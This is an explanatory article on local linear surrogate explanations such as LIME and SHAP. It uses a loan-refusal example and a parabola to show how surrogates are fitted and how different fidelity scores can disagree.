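# Local fidelity and the limits of linear surrogate explanations

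## What a local linear surrogate is and what it claims

A local linear surrogate is a small linear model that approximates a large, complicated one near a single case. People fit surrogates to explain individual predictions, because a surrogate has only a handful of weights, which anyone can read. The large model may consist of a thousand decision trees or millions of parameters, too many for anyone to usefully follow its arithmetic from input to output.

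A bank uses a model f to turn a loan application (income, debts, payment history and about forty other entries) into a probability of default. For one applicant, f returns 0.80, and the bank refuses the loan. The input to be explained, x0, is that application. In a similar case in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), refused applicants may want to know why the bank refused them and what they would have to change, so the thing to explain is the particular model the bank uses.

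Here f is a black-box model, meaning that the person explaining it only gives it inputs and reads its outputs. The bank may keep the internals secret, or they may be open but too complicated to help. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues for working this way by choice, because keeping the explanation separate from the model lets one method work for every kind of model. The explanation is usually an attribution, which divides the model's score among the input's features. For a loan, according to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), attributions show how much each feature influenced the decision on a specific applicant.

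Surrogates are older than the current methods. In the mid-1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik queried neural networks and used the outputs to grow decision trees meant to imitate the networks across all inputs. A local surrogate is meant to imitate a model only near a particular input.

### The LIME procedure

The best-known local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It had 21,343 citations by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

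LIME first divides x0 into parts that a person can recognize, such as words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image, or columns in a table. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which parts of x0 remain in an altered copy. The mask of x0 itself is all ones. The surrogate g takes only masks as input, regardless of what kind of input f takes.

LIME next makes altered copies of the input, called perturbations. For text and images, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep and then which ones, and removes the other words or grays out the other patches. It feeds each copy to f and uses the outputs as the target values of a new, small regression problem. This regression does not need the true outcomes for the perturbations, which in the loan example are mostly unavailable because most of the perturbed applicants do not exist.

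Each perturbation z then receives a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x0:

π(z) = exp(−D(x0, z)² / σ²)

When the kernel width σ is small, only close copies of x0 count for much, and as it gets large, distant copies come to count nearly as much.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as one minimization. The explanation of x0 is the g in G that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

G is the family of candidate surrogates, here linear models. L measures how badly g reproduces f near x0. It is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbations, L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where z is the perturbation as f receives it and z′ is its mask. Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. For linear models, LIME sets this penalty to zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and to infinity otherwise.

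Finding the best K features exactly would require searching too many combinations, so LIME approximates the choice. It runs the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights. When the penalty is high, every weight is zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the model, and LIME stops when it has K. It then discards the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and refits those K features by weighted least squares. The resulting weights are the explanation. A positive weight means that the corresponding part of x0 raises the output of f, and a negative weight means that it lowers the output.

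The software differs slightly from the paper. According to the documentation of the *lime package*, by default it does not use the Lasso to choose features, and it fits by ridge regression, which shrinks all weights a little. For a table, it draws 5,000 perturbations, sets σ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and cuts each numerical column into four bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the sampler then picks a bin at random in each column, draws a value inside it, and writes a 1 in the mask if x0 falls in the same bin. So the applicant gets a weight for, say, "debt above 40% of income", but no weight for debt itself. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used different settings, with 200 perturbations per case and a kernel width of 0.1. Both set-ups are called LIME,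 but they are not guaranteed to give the same applicant the same weights.

### A worked fit

Suppose that two features of the refused application are left after selection: high debt and a record of missed payments. A 1 in the mask keeps the applicant's own value, and a 0 replaces it with that of a typical borrower. Two features allow only four masks, counting the unaltered application. Let the squared distance be the number of features replaced, and let σ be 1.2, so that each replacement halves the weight. With invented outputs for f, the fit looks like this:

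| Debt kept | Missed payments kept | f | Weight π | g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.08 |

The surrogate is g = 0.20 + 0.24 × debt + 0.34 × missed payments. The 0.34 is a weighted average of two drops in f. Clearing the missed payments lowers f by 0.40 (from 0.80 to 0.40) if the applicant's debt stays high, but by only 0.22 (from 0.50 to 0.28) if debt is already typical. The first pair of rows carries twice the weight of the second, so the average is (2 × 0.40 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.34. Likewise, the weight on debt is (2 × 0.30 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.24. The intercept of 0.20 makes the weighted errors sum to zero.

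The applicant therefore learns that missed payments count for more than debt. But 0.34 is an average of two different effects, neither of which equals 0.34. The surrogate g also differs from f at x0 itself, giving 0.78 where f gives 0.80. LIME does not require the two to agree there. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) treats that requirement, called anchoring, as the main thing LIME lacks. The proximity weights do bring g closer to f at x0, since with equal weights on all four rows g would give 0.755 there.

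### The claim and its limits

Someone who gives the applicant these two weights is claiming only that, for applications much like this one, f's output moves roughly as g's does. Ribeiro and colleagues call this local fidelity. They reason that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful to a model without describing it in full, so a readable explanation has to be less faithful, but it should at least match the model around the case being explained. The match need not hold further from that case. Income might dominate f across the bank's customers but hardly matter for this applicant, and a surrogate that leaves income out would then be right about this applicant and wrong about most of the others.

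The sampling scheme and the kernel width determine what counts as "near x0", but the finished explanation does not show how large that region is. A list of two weights looks the same whether it holds only for small changes or for half the bank's customers. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) argues that explanations should state clearly which cases they cover, and for that reason proposes if-then rules in place of linear weights.

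There is also no guarantee that a good g exists. The 2016 LIME paper gives two reasons. First, the chosen parts may be unable to represent what the model responds to. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain this, because every patch has the tone. Second, if f is highly non-linear even close to x0, there may be no faithful sparse linear model. More perturbations do not help in that case, because even the best sparse linear model fits f poorly.

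As a remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful g is on the perturbations and showing that estimate to the user. They add that the estimate could also be used to choose between families of surrogates, such as a linear model for one applicant and a small tree for another. They left that to future work because linear explanations did well in their experiments, where LIME recovered over 90% of the features that two simple classifiers relied on. The lime package returns such an estimate with every fit, as an R² (the share of the variation in f's outputs that g reproduces). For the four rows above, the R² is 0.96, and the bank decides whether to tell the applicant.

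### SHAP values and gradients as linear surrogates

LIME presents itself as a surrogate. Other popular attributions do not, though one can read them the same way.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the difference between f's average output and its output at x0 among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features' values could become known.

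Lundberg and Lee show that these numbers are also the weights of a linear function of the mask, and that weighted linear regression on perturbations produces them if it uses a particular kernel in place of LIME's. SHAP's kernel puts infinite weight on the full mask and on the empty one, which forces g to equal f at both. On the four rows of the loan example, with the typical borrower's 0.28 as the starting point, SHAP gives debt 0.21 and missed payments 0.31, and 0.28 + 0.21 + 0.31 is exactly 0.80. The error is larger in the two middle rows, where g now overshoots f by 0.09. Both sets of weights are best fits to the same four numbers, under different choices of how much each row matters.

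The gradient of f at x0 lists the slope of f for each feature, so it also defines a linear model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight common methods, including LIME, the regression form of SHAP and plain gradients, all fit a linear model to f around x0. The methods differ in the neighborhood they use and the kind of error they minimize. Plain gradients are the limiting case in which the neighborhood shrinks to a point and the fit matches slopes instead of outputs. For the applicant, a gradient gives the effect of one more dollar of debt, while the LIME weight above gives the effect of having this debt instead of a typical amount.

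Han and colleagues also object to LIME's masks. Strictly speaking, g can approximate f only if both take the same inputs, so a g that accepts only zeros and ones does not approximate an f that accepts any income and any debt. It can approximate f only on the perturbations that the masks represent.

### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about the world

None of the steps above uses data on who actually defaults. The surrogate is fitted to the outputs of f, so a surrogate that copies f perfectly copies f's errors too. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, concludes that we have to assess fidelity and real-world accuracy separately.

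Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy, the percentage of test cases that the tree classified correctly, and fidelity, the percentage on which it agreed with the network. On a set of heart-disease records, their tree matched the network better than it predicted the disease, with 94.1% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was quite a good classifier but a somewhat worse explanation of the network, with 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity.

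A faithful explanation of a flawed model can be useful because it exposes the flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the formatting of the messages and have no bearing on religion. On separately collected web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, only slightly better than chance. The explanation was a good warning about the classifier, though it would have misled anyone who took it as information about religious writing.

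Which of the two a person needs depends on their goal. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the Shapley value, one that credits only features the model uses and one that also credits features correlated with them. When hypothetical loan applicants changed their top-ranked features to average values, the predicted risk of default fell much faster under the first version. In a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determine the response to a drug, the second version found more of the true genes. It did better because the goal was to learn about the biology, and the model's selection among genes that vary together was somewhat arbitrary. The refused applicant is in the first situation, because the lender will use f to assess the next application even if f is wrong about how missed payments relate to default.

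## Scores that compare a surrogate with its model

The R² of 0.96 in the loan example is one measure of how well g matches f. Researchers use about a dozen others and call most of them "fidelity", though a surrogate can score well on one and badly on another. Even the direction of the scale varies. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average error, so lower fidelity is, "somewhat paradoxically", better.

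All of these scores need only queries to f. In the formulas below, z₁ to zₘ are the inputs used to score the surrogate, and g(z) is g's output for the mask of z.

### Average error and R²

The weighted sum of squared errors that LIME minimizes is an obvious candidate. For the four rows of the loan example it comes to 0.0036. The number means little by itself, because it grows with the number of perturbations and shrinks when a narrow kernel gives most of them almost no weight. Dividing by the total weight (2.25) and taking the square root gives 0.04, so g is typically off by four percentage points. This is the root mean squared error. With equal weights it is

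RMSE = √( (1/m) Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² )

When f returns probabilities, squared error can also be interpreted using the Brier score, which forecasters often use. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Burger points out that if f(x) were the true probability of default, reporting g(x) instead would worsen the Brier score by (g(x) − f(x))² on average. Squared error treats a gap of 0.02 the same everywhere on the scale, which may not suit rare events. For classifiers, *ExplainReduce* uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. By that measure, the gap between 0.01 and 0.03 is about fourteen times as large as the gap between 0.50 and 0.52.

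RMSE is in the units of f, so the bank can judge whether an error of 0.04 matters. But it does not show how hard f was to approximate. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used LIME to explain a naive Bayes classifier of wines, and LIME's average RMSE fell from 0.652 at the default kernel width to 0.009 at a width of 0.1. A constant prediction of 0.5 has an RMSE of at most 0.5 on probabilities, so LIME did worse than a constant at the default width. Its error was tiny at the narrower width, but f may hardly vary over so small a region, so a constant might do nearly as well there.

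R² makes the comparison with a constant explicit:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σ (f(zᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average output of f on the same inputs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, note that R² has no lower limit, and that a negative value means g is worse than the constant. An R² near 0 does not always mean that the explanation misses the model's local behavior and is unreliable, as a small example will show. But people often judge explanations by R², and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to scanned pages, interprets values near 0 this way.

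### A parabola scored several ways

Let f(x) = x², with one feature. Draw perturbations from a normal distribution centered on x0 with standard deviation σ, and weight them equally, so that σ sets the size of the neighborhood through the sampling. Each perturbation is x0 + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and

f = x0² + 2·x0·σZ + σ²Z²

A line can match the middle term exactly. It cannot match the last one, because Z² is uncorrelated with Z. The best it can do is to add the average of that term, which is σ². The best line is therefore

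g(x) = x0² + σ² + 2·x0·(x − x0)

Its slope, 2·x0, is the true slope of f at x0. Its error is σ²(Z² − 1), and since Z² has variance 2, the RMSE is √2·σ². The linear term adds 4·x0²·σ² to the variance of f and the curved term adds 2·σ⁴, which gives

R² = 2·x0² / (2·x0² + σ²)

| x0 | σ | RMSE | R² | Error at x0 | Largest error within 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.67 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
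| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

R² is the only column that depends on x0. At the bottom of the parabola the best line is flat, so it reproduces none of the variation in f and R² is 0 at every width. The RMSE, however, shrinks towards 0 as the neighborhood does, so a reader might keep this explanation because of its RMSE or reject it because of its R². For small changes the flat line is not misleading, because the feature has almost no effect there.

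### Agreement on labels

Many studies compare only the classes that f and g pick, ignoring the size of their outputs. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the classes match. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) defined local fidelity as a surrogate's agreement with a classifier within a neighborhood of a chosen radius, and later work used this idea with various measures of agreement.

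Accuracy can be high even when g has learned nothing. Suppose outputs of 4 or more on the parabola count as "high". With x0 = 0 and σ = 1, g is a flat line at 1, so it never predicts "high", while f predicts it for the 4.6% of perturbations at least two units from x0. The two agree on about 95% of perturbations, even though R² is 0.

The F1 score is a common alternative. It treats f's labels as the truth and combines two rates for a chosen class: how often g is right when it predicts that class, and how many of the class's members it finds. If TP counts the inputs that both models put in the class, and FP and FN count those that only g or only f puts there, then

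F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For the flat line, F1 is 0 if the chosen class is "high" and 0.98 if it is "low". *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) reports the true-positive and true-negative rates separately, which would show that the line classifies every "low" case correctly but no "high" cases.

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, make two objections to F1. First, most inputs near x0 fall in the same class as x0, so the neighborhood is badly unbalanced. Second, F1 counts trivial differences as errors close to a decision boundary. If f gives 0.51 and g gives 0.49, the outputs nearly match but the labels differ. F1 can also miss large differences because, as Burger notes, 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same label.

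Sevillano-García and colleagues propose the mean agreement between probabilities instead:

(1/m) Σ (1 − |f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)| / C)

C is the largest possible distance between two lists of class probabilities, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. This fixes the problem at the boundary, but like RMSE, the score does not adjust for how much f varies. If f stays between 0.90 and 0.94, a surrogate that always returns 0.92 scores at least 0.98. In their own tests on image classifiers, the researchers found that LIME's score rose as they cut the images into more patches. They attribute this partly to the perturbations being closer to the original image.

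Another score is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that g gives a higher output to a random input from f's positive class than to a random one from its negative class, so 50% is no better than random guessing. AUC needs no threshold for g, but it depends only on how g ranks the inputs, so a surrogate that always returned a tenth of f's output would have a perfect AUC.

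The AUC is also undefined when every input in the neighborhood has the same class, so Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, widened the sphere around each x0 until it included test cases from the other class. LIME's average AUC was then at least 99.5% on every linear model they tried, but only 59.5% for a decision tree on an artificial dataset with two heavily overlapping classes.

### Agreement at the input, and the worst case

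A person who receives an explanation of a 0.80 may reasonably expect it to add up to 0.80. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, call this local concordance and include it in LEAF, a software package for evaluating linear explanations:

concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x0) − g(x0)|)

The score uses only the K features that the user sees, so even SHAP, which matches f exactly when it keeps every feature, can get an imperfect score.

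According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, LIME sometimes has a lower average error than anchored methods because its surrogate doesn't have to match f(x0). For the parabola, the best line misses f(x0) by σ², and forcing it to match f(x0) raises the RMSE from √2·σ² to √3·σ².

Perfect concordance is weak evidence about anything beyond x0. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, report SHAP fidelities of 1.00 for a neural network that detects power faults and 0.998 for one that predicts buildings' energy use, and conclude that the explanations are faithful. But their formula compares f with the sum of the SHAP values only at the explained inputs, where SHAP makes the two agree by design. For LIME, they measure fidelity with a different and much harder test, a weighted R² over perturbations.

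The strictest score is the largest error anywhere in a ball of radius r around x0:

max |f(z) − g(z)| over all z with ‖z − x0‖ ≤ r

A small worst-case error guarantees that the surrogate is close to the model at every input in the ball, which no average can guarantee. But if the model is a black box, a finite number of queries gives only the largest error found so far, and the true maximum may be higher. A single rare input can also determine the score. If f jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere inside the ball, every continuous surrogate has a worst-case error of at least 0.5, even if almost no inputs lie near the jump.

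### Predicted changes

An applicant usually cares less about g's output than about what would happen if something changed. The infidelity measure of Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests this directly. Let φ be the list of weights and I a random change to the input. Then

infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x0) − f(x0 − I)))² ]

The first term is the change in output that the weights predict, and the second is the actual change in f. The score uses only these changes, so g's intercept doesn't affect it, and it equals the mean squared error of a surrogate constrained to match f at x0. For the parabola, the score is 3σ⁴, compared with an error of 2σ⁴ for the line fitted without that constraint.

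The explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of the perturbation I. Yeh and colleagues prove that it approaches the gradient when the perturbations are tiny steps in one feature at a time. When each perturbation removes one whole feature, it is occlusion, which records how far the output drops at each removal. When the perturbations remove random subsets of features, drawn with suitable probabilities, it is the Shapley value. Each of these methods is therefore the most faithful one under its own perturbations, and infidelity can be used to choose between them only after someone decides which changes to the input are of interest.

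Prescriptivity, another of LEAF's scores, asks whether the change that g recommends would bring f to its decision boundary. For a boundary at ½, it finds the nearest point to x0 at which g equals ½. With weights w, that point is

x′ = x0 + (½ − g(x0)) · w / ‖w‖²

and the score is 1 − 2·|f(x′) − ½|. (The formula in the paper instead moves each feature far enough to close the whole gap alone, which overshoots as soon as two features move.) A score of 1 means that f, too, puts x′ exactly on the boundary. In one example, which Amparore and colleagues chose because it worked well, a neural network gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. Changing the three features in the explanation, among them a systolic blood pressure of 235 that fell to 125.5, brought the score to about 0.49.

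The score penalizes overshooting as much as falling short, although an applicant might not mind exceeding the threshold by a wide margin. Sevillano-García and colleagues add that a feature that is either present or absent cannot change by a fraction, and that with three or more classes, reaching 50% need not change the predicted class. Their version removes the features that most favor the predicted class until g switches to another class, and compares the probabilities from f and g at that point.

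A good local fit does not ensure a good recommendation. If the boundary for the parabola is at 4 and the starting point is x0 = 1, the right answer is x = 2. The line for σ = 1 has an R² of 0.67 and reaches 4 at exactly x = 2. The line for σ = 0.1 has an R² of 0.995 but reaches 4 only at x = 2.495, where f is 6.2. This second line fits better near x0, but the boundary is far from x0.

### When the scores disagree

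Amparore and colleagues show the same kind of conflict on real data. They trained a random forest of 50 trees on ten features, mainly personality traits, to predict whether someone frequently uses caffeine. They then explained the forest's prediction for one person, a probability of 0.72, by running LIME and SHAP 50 times each, with 5,000 samples per run and four features per explanation. They measured local fidelity as F1 on LIME-style perturbations.

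| | Local fidelity (F1) | Local concordance |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.762 | 0.78 |
| SHAP | 0.375 | 0.949 |

SHAP also had better prescriptivity. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that LIME leads on fidelity partly because it fits its surrogate to this kind of neighborhood. They add that F1 can be low either because g is a poor model of the whole neighborhood or because the neighborhood lies across a curved boundary that no line could follow.

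They then explained the predictions that each of six types of model made for 100 people. Both methods had poor fidelity for neural networks and kernel classifiers (support vector machines with curved boundaries), however many features the explanations kept. Only the linear and logistic models, which least need surrogates, reliably got prescriptive explanations. Those two were also by far the worst predictors on this dataset, with accuracies of about 0.58 and 0.59, against 0.90 for the neural network and 0.93 for the kernel classifier.

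Disagreement of this sort can arise without noise or bad sampling. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity and two other common scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a short list of features. Sufficiency is the drop in f's output when only the listed features remain, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the listed features are removed, and a large drop is good.

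Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, as a variation on the loan example shows. Suppose the applicant's missed payments appear in both the bank's own records and a credit bureau's, and either record has the same effect as both. Let f be 0.90 for the full application, 0.70 with one or both records but typical debt, and 0.30 with high debt but neither record. An explanation that lists only the bank's record does well on sufficiency, with a drop of 0.20, but scores 0 on comprehensiveness because removing that record leaves f at 0.90. An explanation that lists only debt does worse on sufficiency, with a drop of 0.60, but better on comprehensiveness, with a drop of 0.20.

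Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with x0, which responses from f count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. They argue that no score is correct in general, because a list of weights can be read as different claims about the model. Whoever uses the explanation has to decide which claim to test before choosing a score. The refused applicant who wants to know what to change has more reason to use prescriptivity than R².

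### Scoring on fresh perturbations

Any score computed on the perturbations used for the fit overstates how well g matches f. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the error on those perturbations, and part of the resulting match is due to chance and will not carry over to new ones. If f's outputs had nothing to do with the features, a regression with p features and n equally weighted perturbations would have an R² of about p / (n − 1) on average. With the bank's forty or so features and 200 perturbations, that is about 0.2. With the lime package's default of 5,000 perturbations it is below 0.01, though a narrow kernel can leave only a few of them with any real weight. Selecting the best K features from a long list inflates the score further. The lime package computes the R² it returns on the fitting perturbations.

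*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* gives an upper limit on the gap. For outputs between −1 and 1, the expected error of a linear explanation (a quarter of the mean squared error) exceeds its error on m fitting samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

((B + 1)² / √m) · (√(2 ln 2d) + ¼·√(2 ln(2/δ)))

where d is the number of features and B limits the total size of the weights. The limit is very cautious. To guarantee a gap below 0.1 for an explanation with five features out of 100, at 95% confidence, it requires about 2.9 million samples, while far fewer sufficed in the paper's experiments.

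Drawing new perturbations is easier because it requires only more queries to f. Burger fitted each surrogate on 3,000 perturbations and scored it on an independent 4,500. Shrestha and colleagues generated 50,000 for scoring.

Fresh samples remove the effect of luck on a score, but they do not make scores from different neighborhoods comparable. *ABLE* (2025) introduces a method that fits its surrogate to pairs of points on either side of the decision boundary. It reports R² on separate evaluation points for 18 combinations of dataset and neural network. LIME's R² averaged 0.502 and ranged from 0.026 to 0.946, while the best version of the new method averaged 0.906. Each method's evaluation points came from its own kind of neighborhood, so the choice of neighborhood may explain some of the difference.

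## How the score depends on where it is measured

A surrogate's score can go from good to terrible without any change in the surrogate or the model. For the parabola f(x) = x², with x0 = 1 and σ = 1, the best line is g(x) = 2x. Keep that line, and score it on inputs from a normal distribution around x0 with standard deviation τ:

| τ | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −23 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
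| 1 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 15.0 | −0.14 |

The line has the right slope at x0 but is 1 too high there. Very close to x0, f varies so little that a constant fits it much better than the line does. With τ = 3, many of the inputs are so far from x0 that the parabola is well away from the line. Only the row with τ = 1 uses the same conditions as the fit.

Burger therefore writes the region into the definition of the score:

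D_μ(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], where X comes from μ

Here μ is the evaluation distribution, which may differ from the fitting distribution. The score has no definite meaning until μ is specified, and researchers use the name "local fidelity" for quite different choices of μ. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos score on perturbations generated around x0, while Shrestha and colleagues keep theirs within a stated radius. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues compared the neighborhoods of six surrogate methods in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021). They found general agreement that a surrogate should match f near x0, but no shared definition of "near".

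### Averages that hide a bad fit near the input

The score over a neighborhood is a weighted average. If we divide the neighborhood into regions A₁ to A_K, then

D_μ = Σ μ(A_k) · D_k

where μ(A_k) is the share of the evaluation inputs that fall in region k, and D_k is the mean squared disagreement there. A region with few inputs hardly affects the total, and the region right around x0 often has very few.

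Burger measured this effect on two moons, a standard test problem in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. A neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons learned from 2,000 points to tell the crescents apart. Burger then chose 50 inputs almost on the decision boundary, where the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. The surrogates were logistic models, which pass a linear function of the features through an S-shaped curve to keep the output between 0 and 1. For each input, Burger fitted a surrogate to normally distributed perturbations with a standard deviation of 1 in both features, and scored it on fresh perturbations from the same distribution.

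| Distance from x0 | Share of inputs | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighborhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate disagreed with the network about twice as much near x0 as it did overall. At x0 itself, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 0.50, a typical surrogate gave about 0.31 or 0.69.

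The last column is Burger's own measure, which compares the surrogate with a reference predictor r on the same inputs:

TMS_μ(g; r) = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / D_μ(r, f)

The skill score is read like R², and would equal it if r were the average output of f over the evaluation inputs. Burger's r is instead the average over the fitting perturbations, which cover the whole neighborhood, so it is not the best constant for the small region around x0. The 0.258 is therefore a little high, since an R² for that region alone could not be higher and would probably be lower.

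The experiment was a hard test for the surrogates because all 50 inputs lay at a boundary, where the network's output changes fastest, and because the crescents are only about three units across, so the perturbations covered much of the dataset. Surrogates for inputs deep inside one class might fit better near x0. In realistic problems with more features, though, an even smaller share of the perturbations would land near x0. With ten features and the same kind of perturbations, only about 1.5 in a billion would land within 0.3 of it. An evaluation with a few thousand inputs would contain none of these, so the overall score would not depend on how g behaves there.

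### Changing the radius

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, kept the surrogate fixed and varied the region where they scored it. They trained a random forest on the two-moons dataset, explained three of its predictions with LIME at the default settings, and computed each surrogate's AUC on points spread evenly over balls of growing radius around the input. LIME's surrogates matched the forest significantly less well in the small balls than in the large ones.

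The plots suggest that this happened because a feature that mattered everywhere hid the effect of one that mattered only locally. LIME's three boundary lines had similar slopes, close to that of the line that would best divide the whole dataset, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three inputs.

Laugel and colleagues then repeated the test on real data, in balls with a radius of 5% of the distance from x0 to the farthest data point. For a forest that predicts credit card defaults, LIME's average AUC was 0.67. Tuning the kernel width to the dataset raised it only to 0.70. Their own method, which samples around the nearest point of the decision boundary instead of around x0, reached 0.85. For predictions about tennis matches, the tuned kernel did slightly worse than the default (0.83 against 0.85). They acknowledge that a ball can be too small to reach the decision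 boundary, which makes the score less meaningful.

*OptiLIME* (2020) seems to find the opposite, because R² falls there as the kernel gets wider. But the kernel width in that experiment sets both the region where LIME fits the surrogate and the region where it scores it. A smooth function is closer to linear in a smaller region, so narrowing both regions should raise the score. Laugel and colleagues changed only the scoring region, and a surrogate fitted mostly to distant inputs does badly when scored close to x0. Both results can be right, and a plot of "fidelity against locality" is ambiguous unless readers know which region changed. *Understanding surrogate explanations* recommends examining a range of region sizes instead of assuming that one is correct.

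### Why LIME's default width is not very local

The proximity weights are supposed to keep LIME's fit close to x0. For tables, the default settings barely do so. Garreau and von Luxburg give the weight that the software uses as exp(−c / 2σ²), where c is the number of columns in which a perturbation falls outside x0's bin. (The 2 is absent from the formula in the original LIME paper.) With n columns and the default σ of ¾√n in the *lime package*, the weight is

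π = exp(−8c / 9n)

A perturbation that differs from x0 in every column still has a weight of exp(−8/9), or about 0.41, however many columns there are. With four equally likely bins per column, a typical perturbation differs in three quarters of the columns and has a weight of 0.51. For the bank's forty columns, about 95% of perturbations have weights between 0.46 and 0.57. Only about three of the 5,000 perturbations share the applicant's bin in at least half of the columns. The fit is therefore close to an ordinary regression over the bank's whole range of customers.

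Garreau and von Luxburg note that when the default width is large, the kernel becomes redundant and LIME might as well give every perturbation a weight of 1. They still consider the default satisfactory because narrower kernels cause other problems. The weights in the explanation shrink towards zero as the width σ does, and they can change sign at intermediate widths. In an example with wine data, the same feature counted for the prediction at some widths and against it at others. Poyiadzi and colleagues object that the default depends only on the number of features and so cannot adapt to the input. *LIME and Neighborhood* reports that the R version of LIME has a different default, √n.

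The bins also limit how well tabular LIME can score close to x0. Every input that shares all of x0's bins has the same mask, so g gives all of them the same output. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that any two such inputs also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the evaluation distribution stays inside those bins, g is constant there, so its R² cannot be above 0.

### What goes wrong as the kernel shrinks

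Narrowing the kernel cannot make a mask-based surrogate arbitrarily local, because a mask either keeps a feature or removes it, so even the nearest perturbations differ from x0 by one whole feature. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) traces LIME's failure at small kernel widths σ to the order of its steps. LIME draws its perturbations without regard to σ and only then weights them. As σ approaches zero, almost all of the weight falls on x0 itself, and a regression on one point cannot determine any slopes.

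In the loan example, suppose LIME draws 5,000 perturbations, spread evenly over the four masks, with σ = 0.25. A perturbation with one feature replaced has a weight of exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. The 1,250 copies of that mask have a combined weight of 0.00014, which is tiny next to the software's default ridge penalty of 1. The penalty shrinks the coefficients the applicant would receive to about 0.00004 for debt and 0.00006 for missed payments. Without it, they would approach 0.30 and 0.40, the effects of replacing each feature alone. The weighted RMSE is still only about 0.0002, because nearly all of the weight is at x0, where g matches f. An empty explanation is therefore almost perfect by RMSE, even though its R² is close to 0.

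The weights can be far smaller than this. For an image with 20 patches, *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) calculates a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ for a perturbation that removes half of the patches, again with σ = 0.25. This figure assumes Euclidean distance between masks. The lime package uses cosine distance for images by default, which gives much larger weights. *GLIME* also notes that weighting does not make distant samples local. On a large collection of photographs, LIME's perturbations were about 0.7 times as far from the original image as a completely black image would be.

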